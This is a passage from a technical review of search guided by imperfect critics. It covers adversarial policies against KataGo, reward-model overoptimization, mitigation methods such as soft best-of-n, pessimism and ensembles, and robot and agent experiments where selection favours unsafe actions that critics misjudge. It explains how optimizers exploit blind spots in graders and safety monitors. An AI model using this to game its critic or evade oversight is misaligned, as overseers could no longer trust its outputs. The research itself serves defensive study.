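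Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, whose network it could query but not inspect. The first adversary won by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers added a rule against such passes, and that adversary then lost all 1,000 of its test games. They repeated the training against the defended version and found a different weakness. KataGo misjudges the safety of large groups of its own stones that form a ring, and the new adversary learned to capture them:

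| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Undefended | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Undefended | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search reduced KataGo's weakness but did not remove it. KataGo still lost most games to the adversary when it used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it is not a strong player in general.

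KataGo's value estimates suggest why search helped so little. Its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical lost game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. If the value network makes the same error on all the nearby positions, comparing more of them helps little unless the search looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. Other people have since used it against several other leading programs, which made the same error.

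KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained the trap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked the improved program and two systems of their own. One of these had gone through nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender trained in turn. The other used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. All three played with 65,536 visits per move:

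| Defence | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the trap (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The two training-based defences largely stopped the attacks they had trained on, but new variants still succeeded, even though a human player would find the variants much alike and about equally easy to counter. A new adversary beat the nine-round system in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096, so training combined with more search was much stronger against that attack. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation compared with finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much as training the defender.

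### How an opponent differs from a search

These defeats do not show that KataGo's own search leads it into traps. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier player who had exploited either weakness. Their second adversary needed about 2,200 GPU-days of training aimed only at beating KataGo.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes when a system is likely to exploit a learned model that is meant to help it. The risk is higher if the system is optimizing for that model's output than if its goal is largely independent of the output. The risk also grows with the system's abilities and available computation. By this standard, a critic that steers generation is at risk of being exploited, because the search maximizes its score. A critic that only monitors finished text is at less risk, unless someone trains the language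 model against it or the language model has learned that the critic is there.

Guided generation falls somewhere between KataGo's ordinary play and an attack on it. The search favours outputs that the critic overrates, as an opponent would, but it chooses among candidates from a base model that was not trained to fool the critic. A hostile user, who can try many prompts and keep the ones that the critic misjudges, is closer to the Go adversary.

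Searching further is less likely to expose errors in a language model's critic than in KataGo's. A deeper search in Go eventually reaches positions where a capture is plain on the board, but a longer search over text usually ends with another score from the same critic, unless the task has an independent check, such as a known answer to a mathematics problem.

### The argument against maximizing a grader

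Since 2022, alignment researchers have debated a more general argument. Suppose an AI system proposes plans, a grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce, and the system's only aim is a high grade. If the grader overrates some plan so much that it scores higher than any accurately graded plan can, the system prefers the overrated plan. An exhaustive search over all possible plans is the extreme case, because it considers every plan that the grader overrates.

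On this view, improving the grader does not solve the problem. Judging plans is often easier than devising them, but that advantage can disappear if the planner has information about how the grader works and searches for plans that fool it. Statistical corrections for overestimated scores depend on assumptions about the errors, and a large enough search will find cases where those assumptions fail. The alternative is to build a system whose goal is to get diamonds and that uses its estimates only as a guide. It would have a reason to avoid plans that corrupt its estimates, because those plans would not get it more diamonds.

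One objection is that the argument counts only against simple, static graders facing an enormous space of plans, because developers can update a grader when they discover errors and train it to mark down plans that look suspicious. This is a good point about graders in practice, but the Go results show that updates can fall well short. KataGo's developer knew exactly what the trap looked like and added examples of it for more than a year, but the program still lost to new versions of it.

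Another reply is that the proposed alternative has a similar problem. A system that values diamonds directly must have learned what a diamond is. If it learned to want clear, shiny stones instead, it would pursue them just as relentlessly. Defenders of the alternative answer that slightly wrong values may still lead to acceptable results, while one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin an exhaustive search. Critics respond that a grader can also be imperfect, as long as it is robust enough that the planner using it can't exploit it.

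Sampling from a language model is different from searching for the text that maximizes a score. A model asked to write an essay praising a company usually produces something readable, but searching all possible texts for the one that scores highest as praise might produce the word "good" several hundred times. Exponential reweighting stays close to sampling when λ is small and approaches maximization as λ grows.

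The original argument also excludes the case of a person who thinks of five plans and picks the one that sounds best. Best-of-5 is similar in scale, although it selects only on the score. But considering only a few plans doesn't make them safe, because safety then depends on where the plans come from. For a language model, it depends on how often the base model writes outputs that its critic overrates.

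Best-of-n cannot realistically find the 100-token sequences that fooled the smallest Skywork model. Even if the base model gave every token in one of them a probability of one in ten, it would write that sequence on average once in 10^100 attempts. Choosing the top-scoring of ten candidates at every token could in principle produce it, since the gains in probability multiply from step to step, but only if the critic gave the right token the highest score at every position.

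Padding is a much more realistic problem, because language models often add redundant checks to their solutions without any pressure to do so. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, padded and overrated, a pool of 16 answers has a 56% chance of containing at least one. For small pools, the argument against maximizing a grader is therefore weak when the critic's errors involve strange text, but considerably stronger when they involve text the base model often writes.

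## Ways to limit reliance on the critic

Retraining a critic removes only the errors that someone has already found. A developer can also leave the critic unchanged and give its scores less influence over the output. Most of these methods change only how a system selects among candidates, so they are easy to try, but each works only against certain kinds of error.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws n complete answers, scores them, and picks answer i at random with probability

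exp(λ s_i) / Σ_j exp(λ s_j)

where s_i is the answer's score and λ sets the strength of selection. At λ = 0 every candidate has the same chance, so the result is an ordinary sample from the base model. As λ grows, the rule approaches best-of-n. The method suits a critic whose ranking is broadly right but whose very highest scores are unreliable, because a small lead no longer decides the outcome. Threshold filtering has a similar effect.

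Selection can raise any output's probability only by a limited factor, which is useful for safety. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than n/(1 + (n − 1)e^−λ) times as likely as it was under the base model. Aminian and colleagues use the logarithm of this expression to bound the KL divergence. With λ = 3 and 1,000 candidates, the limit is about 20, whereas ordinary best-of-1,000 can make an output up to 1,000 times as likely.

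As the number of candidates grows with λ fixed, the distribution of selected answers approaches one that reweights whole answers exponentially by score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the remaining KL divergence is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n for scores between 0 and 1. With 1,000 candidates, this bound is 0.04 nats at λ = 5 but 5.5 nats at λ = 10, so it guarantees little when selection is strong.

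Best-of-Poisson approximates the distribution from exponential reweighting with fewer samples. Khalaf and colleagues draw a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, add one, and run best-of-n with that many candidates, so the method uses μ + 1 samples on average. When scores are percentiles, its KL divergence from the original model is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of exponential reweighting with the same average score. The only setting is μ, and if it is too large, the method overoptimizes, as best-of-n does when n is too large.

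Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on AttaQ, a set of prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, and used another language model to judge the results. With a weak critic, quality fell as the pool of candidates grew, but it fell less with softer selection. In their theory, ordinary best-of-n is better when the critic makes no errors, so the right λ depends on the critic. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) tested the method on models that control robots, with 75 candidates at a time. No single selection strength was best for both safety and task success under every type of critic error, and the paper describes the benefit as modest.

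### Setting the strength from known outcomes

HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, chooses n, λ or μ for a developer who has the true rewards for a sample of outputs. It converts the critic's scores to percentiles, pairs each percentile with its true reward, and looks for the setting at which slightly more search would no longer change the expected true reward. For soft best-of-n, the condition is

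Cov(true reward, score percentile) = 0

where the covariance is over the outputs that the rule selects. While it is positive, higher-scoring outputs are still better on average and a larger λ helps. Once it turns negative, λ is too high.

The developer needs the labels only once, so they can come from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every answer. In an experiment where the critic was wrong only about the 5% of answers it scored highest, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when the pool held about 50 or more answers. This comparison overstates the advantage of soft selection, because tuning n would also have kept best-of-n at its peak true reward. If true reward falls as the critic's score rises across the whole range, the best setting is λ = 0, which turns steering off.

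HedgeTune assumes that the true reward has at most one turning point. If there are several, the algorithm can return a bad setting, because slightly more search makes no difference to the true reward at the bottom of a dip, just as at a peak. The counterexample to Khalaf and colleagues' theorem has both a peak and a dip.

A more practical danger is that a random sample of labeled outputs can easily miss the harmful 0.2% that the critic with the blind spot overrates. The true reward then appears to rise with the critic's score across the whole range, and HedgeTune selects as much search as possible. To avoid this, a developer can draw a large pool of outputs and label the ones that score highest.

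### Pessimism and coverage

With best-of-n, a developer who wants a larger pool must also accept stronger selection. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two. Their analysis starts from coverage, which describes how readily the base model produces good answers. For a target distribution π* of good answers, they define

C = E[ π*(y) / π(y) ], averaged over answers y drawn from π*

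A high C means poor coverage. Suppose π* is the base model restricted to its correct answers. If the base model is correct one time in five, each correct answer is five times as likely under π* as under the base model, so C is 5. If it is correct one time in a thousand, C is 1,000.

The other quantity is ε², the critic's mean squared error over the base model's outputs. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error over selected outputs can be as high as nε², and the average error as high as √(nε²). For rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of π* by at most a constant times

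C · log(1/ε)/n + √(nε²)

provided that n is large enough relative to C. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows, because selection can concentrate on the critic's errors. For the critic with the 0.2% blind spot, ε² is 0.002, so the second term is 0.18 at n = 16 and reaches 1 at n = 500, where the guarantee is empty.

Huang and colleagues also construct worst cases in which the shortfall grows in this way. Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n is proportional to ε^(2/3), while that of the best possible method is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.01, these are roughly 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring the other factors.

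Their remedy, inference-time pessimism, comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. It gives each output the weight

w(y) = max(0, (s(y) − c)/β)

where s(y) is the score, β sets how conservative the method is, and c is a cutoff. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw n outputs from the base model and score them.
2. Find the c that makes the average weight equal to 1.
3. Go through a second set of n outputs and accept each with probability w(y)/M, where M is the largest possible weight. Return the first accepted output.
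4. If none passes, return one more sample from the base model.

The weights rise linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as in soft best-of-n. Linear weighting maximizes the average score minus β times the χ² divergence, a measure of change that penalizes large increases in an output's probability more heavily than the KL divergence does. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where pessimistic methods avoid actions whose estimated rewards are uncertain.

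For any β and a large enough number of candidates n, the shortfall is at most a constant times (√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β). This bound doesn't depend on n, so adding candidates can't push the true reward below the level it guarantees. The true reward can still fall as n grows if it starts above that level. The ideal β is √(ε²/C), but developers rarely know ε or C.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using 8,192 candidates per question. These are the percentage changes in accuracy relative to Phi-3-Mini, the base model, with best-of-n first and pessimism second:

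| Critic | GSM8K | MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

Pessimism helped most clearly with the smallest critic on GSM8K, where best-of-n did worse than no selection. Many of the other differences are within the margins of error. The researchers also used the best β for pessimism but fixed n at a very large value for best-of-n. They suspect that tasks with simple right or wrong answers favour best-of-n because, under their theory, it is already close to optimal on such tasks if n is well chosen.

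The 0.2% blind spot shows how the selection rules differ. If scores are percentiles and each rule uses roughly its best setting, the results are:

| Rule | Setting | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 3 | 0.7% |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 4 | 1.3% |
| Soft best-of-1,000 | λ = 6 | 1.4% |
| Inference-time pessimism, large n | β = 0.4 | 0.4% |

Every row is far below the 86% for ordinary best-of-1,000. But soft selection from 1,000 candidates does worse than taking the best of three. Pessimism does best because it excludes the bottom of the range, where the other unsafe outputs lie, and makes the top-scoring outputs only about 2.2 times as likely. A developer would need true labels to find any of these settings.

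### Penalizing unusual answers

The rules described so far treat answers with the same score alike. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that this makes χ² pessimism too conservative, because it also holds back good but rare answers. Their method, caution, lowers an answer's score only if the answer looks unfamiliar.

The developer first samples ordinary answers from the base model and runs them through the critic. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the critic's internal activations on these answers. It should do well on similar text and badly on anything strange. For each new candidate, the system measures the predictor's squared error α and ranks candidates by

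score − λα

Training the predictor requires prompts but no correctness labels, and computing the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the answer again. The method assumes that overrated answers are unusual.

Yu, Wu and Block used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and OASST as the critic, and trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K questions. The table gives the highest accuracy at any pool size, followed by accuracy at n = 512:

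| Ranking by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Critic and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the penalty worked better without the critic. The critic hurt performance on both, and subtracting the penalty only partly offset this.

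The penalty may work so well alone partly because it rewards the expected format, which matters when a program checks the answers. In one of the researchers' examples, the critic ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. That answer also didn't give the final number in the required format. In another example, caution moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first.

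The predictor must also predict unusual answers poorly. A larger predictor reproduced the critic's activations more accurately but gave lower final accuracy, because it had learned to predict unusual answers too. Predicting the outputs of a random network instead of the critic's activations also worked much worse.

Yu, Wu and Block expect caution to work for safety too, but they tested it only on reasoning. It might barely penalize a harmful answer written in fluent, ordinary prose, yet heavily penalize a careful refusal if the base model rarely refuses.

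### Keeping dissimilar prefixes

Step-by-step search is more likely to lose every viable prefix if the beam consists of near-copies that share the same error. Maximin search, from Joo and Klabjan, therefore chooses the m prefixes that maximize

Σ s_i − B · √(Σ_i Σ_j K_ij)

Both sums run over the chosen prefixes. K_ij is the similarity of prefixes i and j, computed from the critic's internal activations, and ranges from 0 to 1. B is the estimated size of the critic's errors.

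If four prefixes are identical, every K_ij is 1 and the penalty is 4B. If they have nothing in common, each is similar only to itself and the penalty is 2B. The search will therefore choose a completely varied set over four identical prefixes even if its total score is up to 2B lower. Joo and Klabjan prove that the penalty equals the largest possible error in the total score when similar prefixes have similar errors and B limits how large and uneven those errors are. The rule therefore picks the set with the highest total score in the worst case, which explains its name.

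Checking every possible set of prefixes would take too long, so the algorithm builds one greedily, with some randomness, and then swaps prefixes in and out as long as this improves the result. If no true labels are available, it can still run by estimating B from how much the critic's scores vary within a solution. The extra work added only 0.27% to the running time with 16 parallel solutions.

Joo and Klabjan report average relative gains of 17% to 35% over ordinary step-by-step search, but these depend heavily on the small AIME competitions. With Qwen and 16 parallel solutions, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, a relative gain of 88% from seven more correct answers out of 90. Taking simple averages of the relative gains in their published results gives 26% to 28% with 16 parallel solutions and only 3% to 9% with 64. Across all 16 combinations of model, test and budget, the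 average gain was about two percentage points. Maximin search matched or beat best-of-n in every combination.

The researchers also added random noise to the critic's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. At a noise level of 1.0, the accuracy of ordinary search fell by 12.7% relative to its starting level, while that of maximin search changed by 1.4%. This is encouraging, but the noise was independent for each prefix, whereas the method is designed for errors that similar prefixes share.

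Variety in the beam helps only if a good prefix is available and the system can identify the good answer at the end. If the same critic makes the final choice and scores a finished harmful answer too highly, the system can still return that answer, even with maximin search.

### Ensembles of critics

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

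Suppose all five critics give answer X a score of 0.6. Four give answer Y a score of 0.4, but the fifth badly overrates it at 2.0. Choosing by the mean score selects Y, 0.72 to 0.6, while choosing by the lowest score selects X, 0.6 to 0.4. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also selects X, because it lowers Y's score to 0.52 and leaves X's at 0.6. One half was the weight that worked best for Coste and colleagues.

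Their best-of-n results followed this pattern. They used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward and selected from up to 12,500 answers. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 75% over the average single critic. Averaging the critics' scores still led to overoptimization, but the two conservative rules did not. With correct labels, the gain was up to about 30%.

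If all five critics had given Y a score of 2.0, every rule would have chosen it. Suppose each critic's error has standard deviation σ and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error in the mean of k scores then has standard deviation

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With a correlation of 0.5, five critics reduce the error to 0.77σ, and no number of additional critics can bring it below 0.71σ.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why averaging critics helps by proving how quickly the mean converges as an ensemble grows, using separate training runs as its example of different critics. As with Iyengar's language-model judges, averaging cannot remove an error that every run shares. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that disagreement between critics likewise reveals errors specific to one critic but not errors they all share. The paper also cites studies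 from 2025 and 2026 to show that judges with related training data and architectures add less information than their number of votes suggests. Ensembles work better when their members already differ before reward-model training, but the five critics of Coste and colleagues did not differ at that stage.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested an ensemble under stronger optimization pressure by training a language model to score well with several evaluators at once. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, much as happened with a single evaluator. The model had apparently found answers that the evaluators generally scored too highly. Shihab and Afrin's padding exploits, which also raised scores on a critic from a different developer, suggest that a search could find such answers too.

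### Costs and confident errors

| Remedy | True labels | Extra models | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n, best-of-Poisson | To choose λ or μ | None | Almost none beyond sampling |
| HedgeTune | Yes, especially for top-scoring outputs | None | One calibration |
| Inference-time pessimism | To choose β | None | Often a large pool |
| Caution | To choose the penalty's weight | A small predictor | About one more scoring pass |
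| Maximin search | Optional | None | Under 1% in the reported tests |
| Ensemble of k critics | Ordinary training labels | k − 1 critics | k times the scoring |

The hardest error to deal with is a very high score for a harmful answer that reads like ordinary text and that similar critics also score highly, because it looks like a correct judgement. Best-of-n, soft best-of-n, best-of-Poisson and pessimism all give a higher-scoring output at least as much weight as a lower-scoring one, so if a harmful kind of output has the highest scores, none of them can make it rarer than it is without steering. In the blind-spot example, they can remove nearly all the other unsafe outputs, but the overrated 0.2% will always make up at least 0.2% of what they return. HedgeTune can limit the damage by reducing the strength of selection, but even at λ = 0 it only brings the harmful output back to its rate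 in the base model.

Caution can make an overrated output rarer than it was without steering, but only if the output is unusual. It may therefore work against strings of strange tokens, but probably not against ordinary-looking padding. An ensemble of critics can do the same if at least one member scores the output low, so adding a critic trained on different data helps more than adding several trained on the same data. If neither method works, correcting the error requires information from outside the critics, such as human labels for their highest-scoring outputs or a separate test of the finished answer.

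## Safety violations in robots that search over actions

Most of the evidence about search with an imperfect critic comes from mathematics, where the worst outcome is a wrong answer. In experiments with simulated robots, researchers can count harmful events directly, such as a gripper touching a person's hand. They can also replay any action the robot chose in the simulator and compare the critic's score with the true reward.

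### Best-of-n with a faulty critic

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested one such model, π0.5, without changing its weights. They ran it ten times on each of 60 cases from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark of simulated tasks with rules about how to grasp objects and what to avoid touching. The model generates N short action sequences, and a critic predicts the next five control steps of each and scores it, weighting safety and task progress equally. The robot carries out the top-scoring sequence and then chooses again, up to 40 times per episode.

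The critic here is a physics simulator rather than a learned model, and the researchers deliberately added errors to it. One version adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to predicted object positions. Two others simulate an arm that responds too weakly or too strongly to commands. The same simulator without these errors gives the true reward.

| Selection | Completed safely | Episodes with a violation |
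|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, exact critic | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Best of 75, arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Best of 75, noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |

With the three faulty critics pooled, search raised safe completion to 47.0% and lowered violations to 9.1%. The gain in safe completion was about half of that with the exact critic, but the reduction in violations was only about a fifth as large and could be due to chance.

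Safety got worse with more search in some groups of tasks. In one group of human-safety tasks, with the critic that made the arm too strong, going from 30 to 75 candidates lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. In a banana-placing task with the opposite error, violations rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50, although the robot finished the task every time. The samples are small, with violations rising from five to nine of 50 episodes in the first case and from four to eight of ten in the second. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results. With 18 runs per case, which seem to include the original ten, violations in the human-safety group still rose, from 13% to 20%.

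That group is not a clear case of overoptimization, because the critic's average score fell too. A frying-pan task with noisy positions fits the definition better. As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the average predicted reward of the selected actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their true reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task with the faulty critic, but it reached a 100% success rate with the exact one.

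### Unsafe actions that the critic predicts are safe

Khattar and colleagues distinguish two ways a robot can select an unsafe action. In an accepted unsafe choice, the critic predicts the violation, but the action's progress on the task outweighs the penalty. This depends on the relative weights of progress and the penalty, and can happen even with an exact critic. In a missed unsafe choice, the critic wrongly predicts no violation.

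A safety-first rule discards every candidate action with a predicted violation and takes the one that makes the most progress among the rest, which prevents the robot from accepting a predicted violation in exchange for progress. The researchers applied this rule to saved decisions from 40 of the cases, using the critic with noisy positions. The rule still selected an unsafe action 95 times when it considered the first five candidates at each decision, and 161 times when it considered all 75.

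Even with a filter, a robot can choose unsafe actions more often when it considers more candidates. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of candidates are unsafe but pass the filter, and that these always make the most progress, perhaps because the quickest route to the goal passes through someone's hand. The rule then selects an unsafe action whenever the pool contains one of these candidates, which happens 10% of the time with five candidates and 78% with 75. The real increase was much smaller, so unsafe candidates evidently did not always make the most progress.

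Part of the increase may come from how the researchers counted. At 268 decisions, none of the first five candidates passed the filter, so the rule chose nothing and the researchers left those decisions out. With 75 candidates, the rule always chose an action, so the count included those decisions, which may have been unusually dangerous. The other two critics' results avoid this problem because they come from ordinary weighted selection, which always chooses an action. Their missed unsafe choices still rose with N, from 17 to 50 in the weak arm and from 16 to 42 in the strong arm.

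Overall violations did not rise in the same way, presumably because a larger pool more often contains an action that makes progress with no predicted violation, so the robot less often accepts an action predicted to be unsafe. A growing share of the remaining violations are ones the critic cannot detect, and a monitor using the same predictions would miss them too.

### Softer selection and new weights

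Soft best-of-n, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring candidate, helped with all three faulty critics when the researchers used the best of the four strengths they tried:

| Critic, 75 candidates | Safe completion, top score / soft | Violations, top score / soft |
|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% / 53.0% | 7.8% / 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% / 52.2% | 9.5% / 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% / 45.8% | 9.8% / 8.2% |

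The first two results for safe completion are higher than the exact critic's 49.8%. Some of the gain may be luck, since the best strength differed between critics and was identified on the same episodes used for the comparison. The exact critic may also be an imperfect guide, because it looks only five steps ahead.

Recalibration changes the weights on safety and progress. For each type of error, the researchers fitted the pair of weights that gave the selected actions the highest true reward on saved decisions. In the human-safety group that had got worse, violations with 75 candidates fell to two episodes in 50, compared with six for soft selection with the original weights. Across all the test cases, violations fell from 5.4% to 4.4% with the strong arm but rose from 3.2% to 5.1% with the weak one.

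When positions were noisy, the fitted weight on safety was zero, apparently because the critic predicted safety so poorly that ignoring those predictions gave the highest average reward. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%. A developer who tunes a critic for average reward could therefore switch off its safety score unintentionally.

### Planning with learned human preferences

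In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained small networks as critics, using pairs of robot clips in which people or a program had labelled the better clip. The planner starts from a cloned policy, a controller trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each control step, it makes 256 noisy copies of that policy's plan for the next 20 steps, and the critic scores them. The planner averages the plans with weights proportional to exp(score/β), carries out the first action and plans again. A low temperature β means hard search, because nearly all the weight goes to the top-scoring plans.

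The planner used the exact simulator to predict movements, so the critic was the main source of error. These are the true returns (total rewards) on two simulated walkers and two tasks for a robot arm:

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
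| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate-slide, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

The worst case was the drawer task with human labels, where hard search cut the return by 76% compared with the cloned policy. The robot never opened the drawer in 20 runs and instead pulled at the air about 10 cm in front of the handle. Hopper is a partial exception, since hard search did badly there even with a perfect critic. On a window-opening task, search helped at every number of labels tested. These results measure task failure, not safety violations.

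The critics agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out labels, and the critic with the highest agreement performed worst. Held-out pairs often show clearly different behaviour, but the planner must rank 256 variations on one plan. The drawer critic trained on 500 labels agreed with 88% of held-out labels, but its scores for the planner's own proposals correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns.

The human labels had a related gap, because the labellers could not decide between the options in 55 of the 300 pairs, which were close comparisons. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It never opened the drawer when they left out the 55 undecided pairs and ordered the rest by true return.

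### How far to trust a critic

Bakshi and Bose derive a limit on the damage from two quantities. Let w_i be the factor by which selection multiplies the weight of proposal i, so that w_i = 1 for every proposal when there is no search. The distance moved is

s = √(mean of (w_i − 1)²)

and its square is the χ² divergence. Let e_i be the critic's error on proposal i, ē the average error and σ_e the standard deviation of the errors. The gain from selection is the average return of the selected plans minus the average over all proposals. The critic's estimate of this gain is wrong by

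estimated gain − true gain = mean of (w_i − 1)(e_i − ē)

Subtracting ē makes no difference because the terms w_i − 1 average to zero, so an error that affects every proposal equally does no harm. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the mean of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, which gives

|true gain − estimated gain| ≤ σ_e · s

Putting all the weight on the best of 256 plans gives s ≈ 16, while spreading it evenly over the top half gives s = 1. If the scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the top plan has an estimated gain of about 2.8. Its guaranteed gain is then 2.8 − 16σ_e, which is positive only if σ_e is below about 0.18. For the top half, the guaranteed gain is 0.8 − σ_e, which is positive if σ_e is below 0.8. These figures assume the worst case, in which the errors inflate the scores of exactly the plans that are selected. Independent Gaussian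 errors would overstate the top plan's gain by at most 3.3σ_e on average.

If the errors have a standard deviation of at most σ, the best guarantee comes from the linear weights of inference-time pessimism. The new part is how to set β, which makes that method more cautious as it grows. The planner should choose it so that

β · s = σ

The planner can check this condition from its own weights. Lowering β makes the planner favor high-scoring proposals more strongly, and the guaranteed gain rises until β · s falls to σ, then declines. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no selection can guarantee a gain, and the rule weights every proposal equally.

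In practice σ is unknown. Estimates based on disagreement among five critics were too low by a factor of up to 2.8, because critics trained on the same labels shared mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead rank 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and find the share c₁₀₀ that the critic puts in the same order. The estimated correlation is ρ = sin(π(c₁₀₀ − ½)), and σ is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − ρ²). If the critic orders 80% of the pairs correctly, σ is 0.59 times that standard deviation. At 60%, it is 0.95 times, which permits very little search.

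With rankings based on the true return, this rule succeeded in all 50 runs on each of the three arm settings in the table. It scored 840 and 852 on the two drawer settings and 959 on plate-slide, far above hard search. But giving every proposal equal weight scored 852, 852 and 1,051 on the same settings, so the rule worked mostly by searching very little. The cloned policy without a planner outscored the rule on every row except Hopper, where the rule scored 539. The rule prevented large losses but achieved little of the gain possible with a perfect critic.

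The result also depends on who ranks the pairs. When the person who had labelled the critic's training data ranked the 100 pairs, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, because the rule could not detect a bias that the person and the critic shared. The robot succeeded in all 10 runs with a second person's rankings. It also succeeded in all 10 with the first person's rankings after a correction for the many pairs that person had called ties.

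Collecting labels on the planner's own trajectories worked better than caution. When half of the 500 synthetic drawer labels came from those trajectories, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. Adding a penalty for disagreement between critics raised the score to 975, higher than the cloned policy's score.

### From robots to language model agents

The bound applies to any weighted choice among a fixed set of candidates, including best-of-n over a language model's answers. The advice to test a critic on the system's own candidates also applies to language models. The losses may differ in size, because the robots replan after every few movements and an early mistake changes all the later choices. A language model agent, which runs commands or calls online services, resembles these robots more than a model writing a single answer does.

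Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested agents that had to predict an action's consequences before taking it. If the predicted consequences were bad, the system blocked the action and asked for another, which amounts to drawing candidate actions until one looks safe. On digital office tasks, safety scores rose for all four models, by 3 to 10 points out of 100. On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for one model and fell for the other three. The predictors often had high overall accuracy but missed many risky actions.

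Better predictions of single actions may not be enough to prevent safety violations. Zhao and colleagues replaced one model's predictions with the results of running each action in an isolated copy of the environment. The model's safety score on the office tasks was 84.7, compared with 85.1 when it used predictions. Violations still occurred later in the task, after individual actions had passed the check.

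The critic's quality also limits how many attempts are useful. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, generated up to ten complete attempts at each desktop task. With a judge that rated attempts separately, the success rate stopped rising after about four attempts and fell to 50.4% at around ten. The success rate reached 60.2% with a judge that compared descriptions of the attempts side by side.

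### When trying an action does the harm

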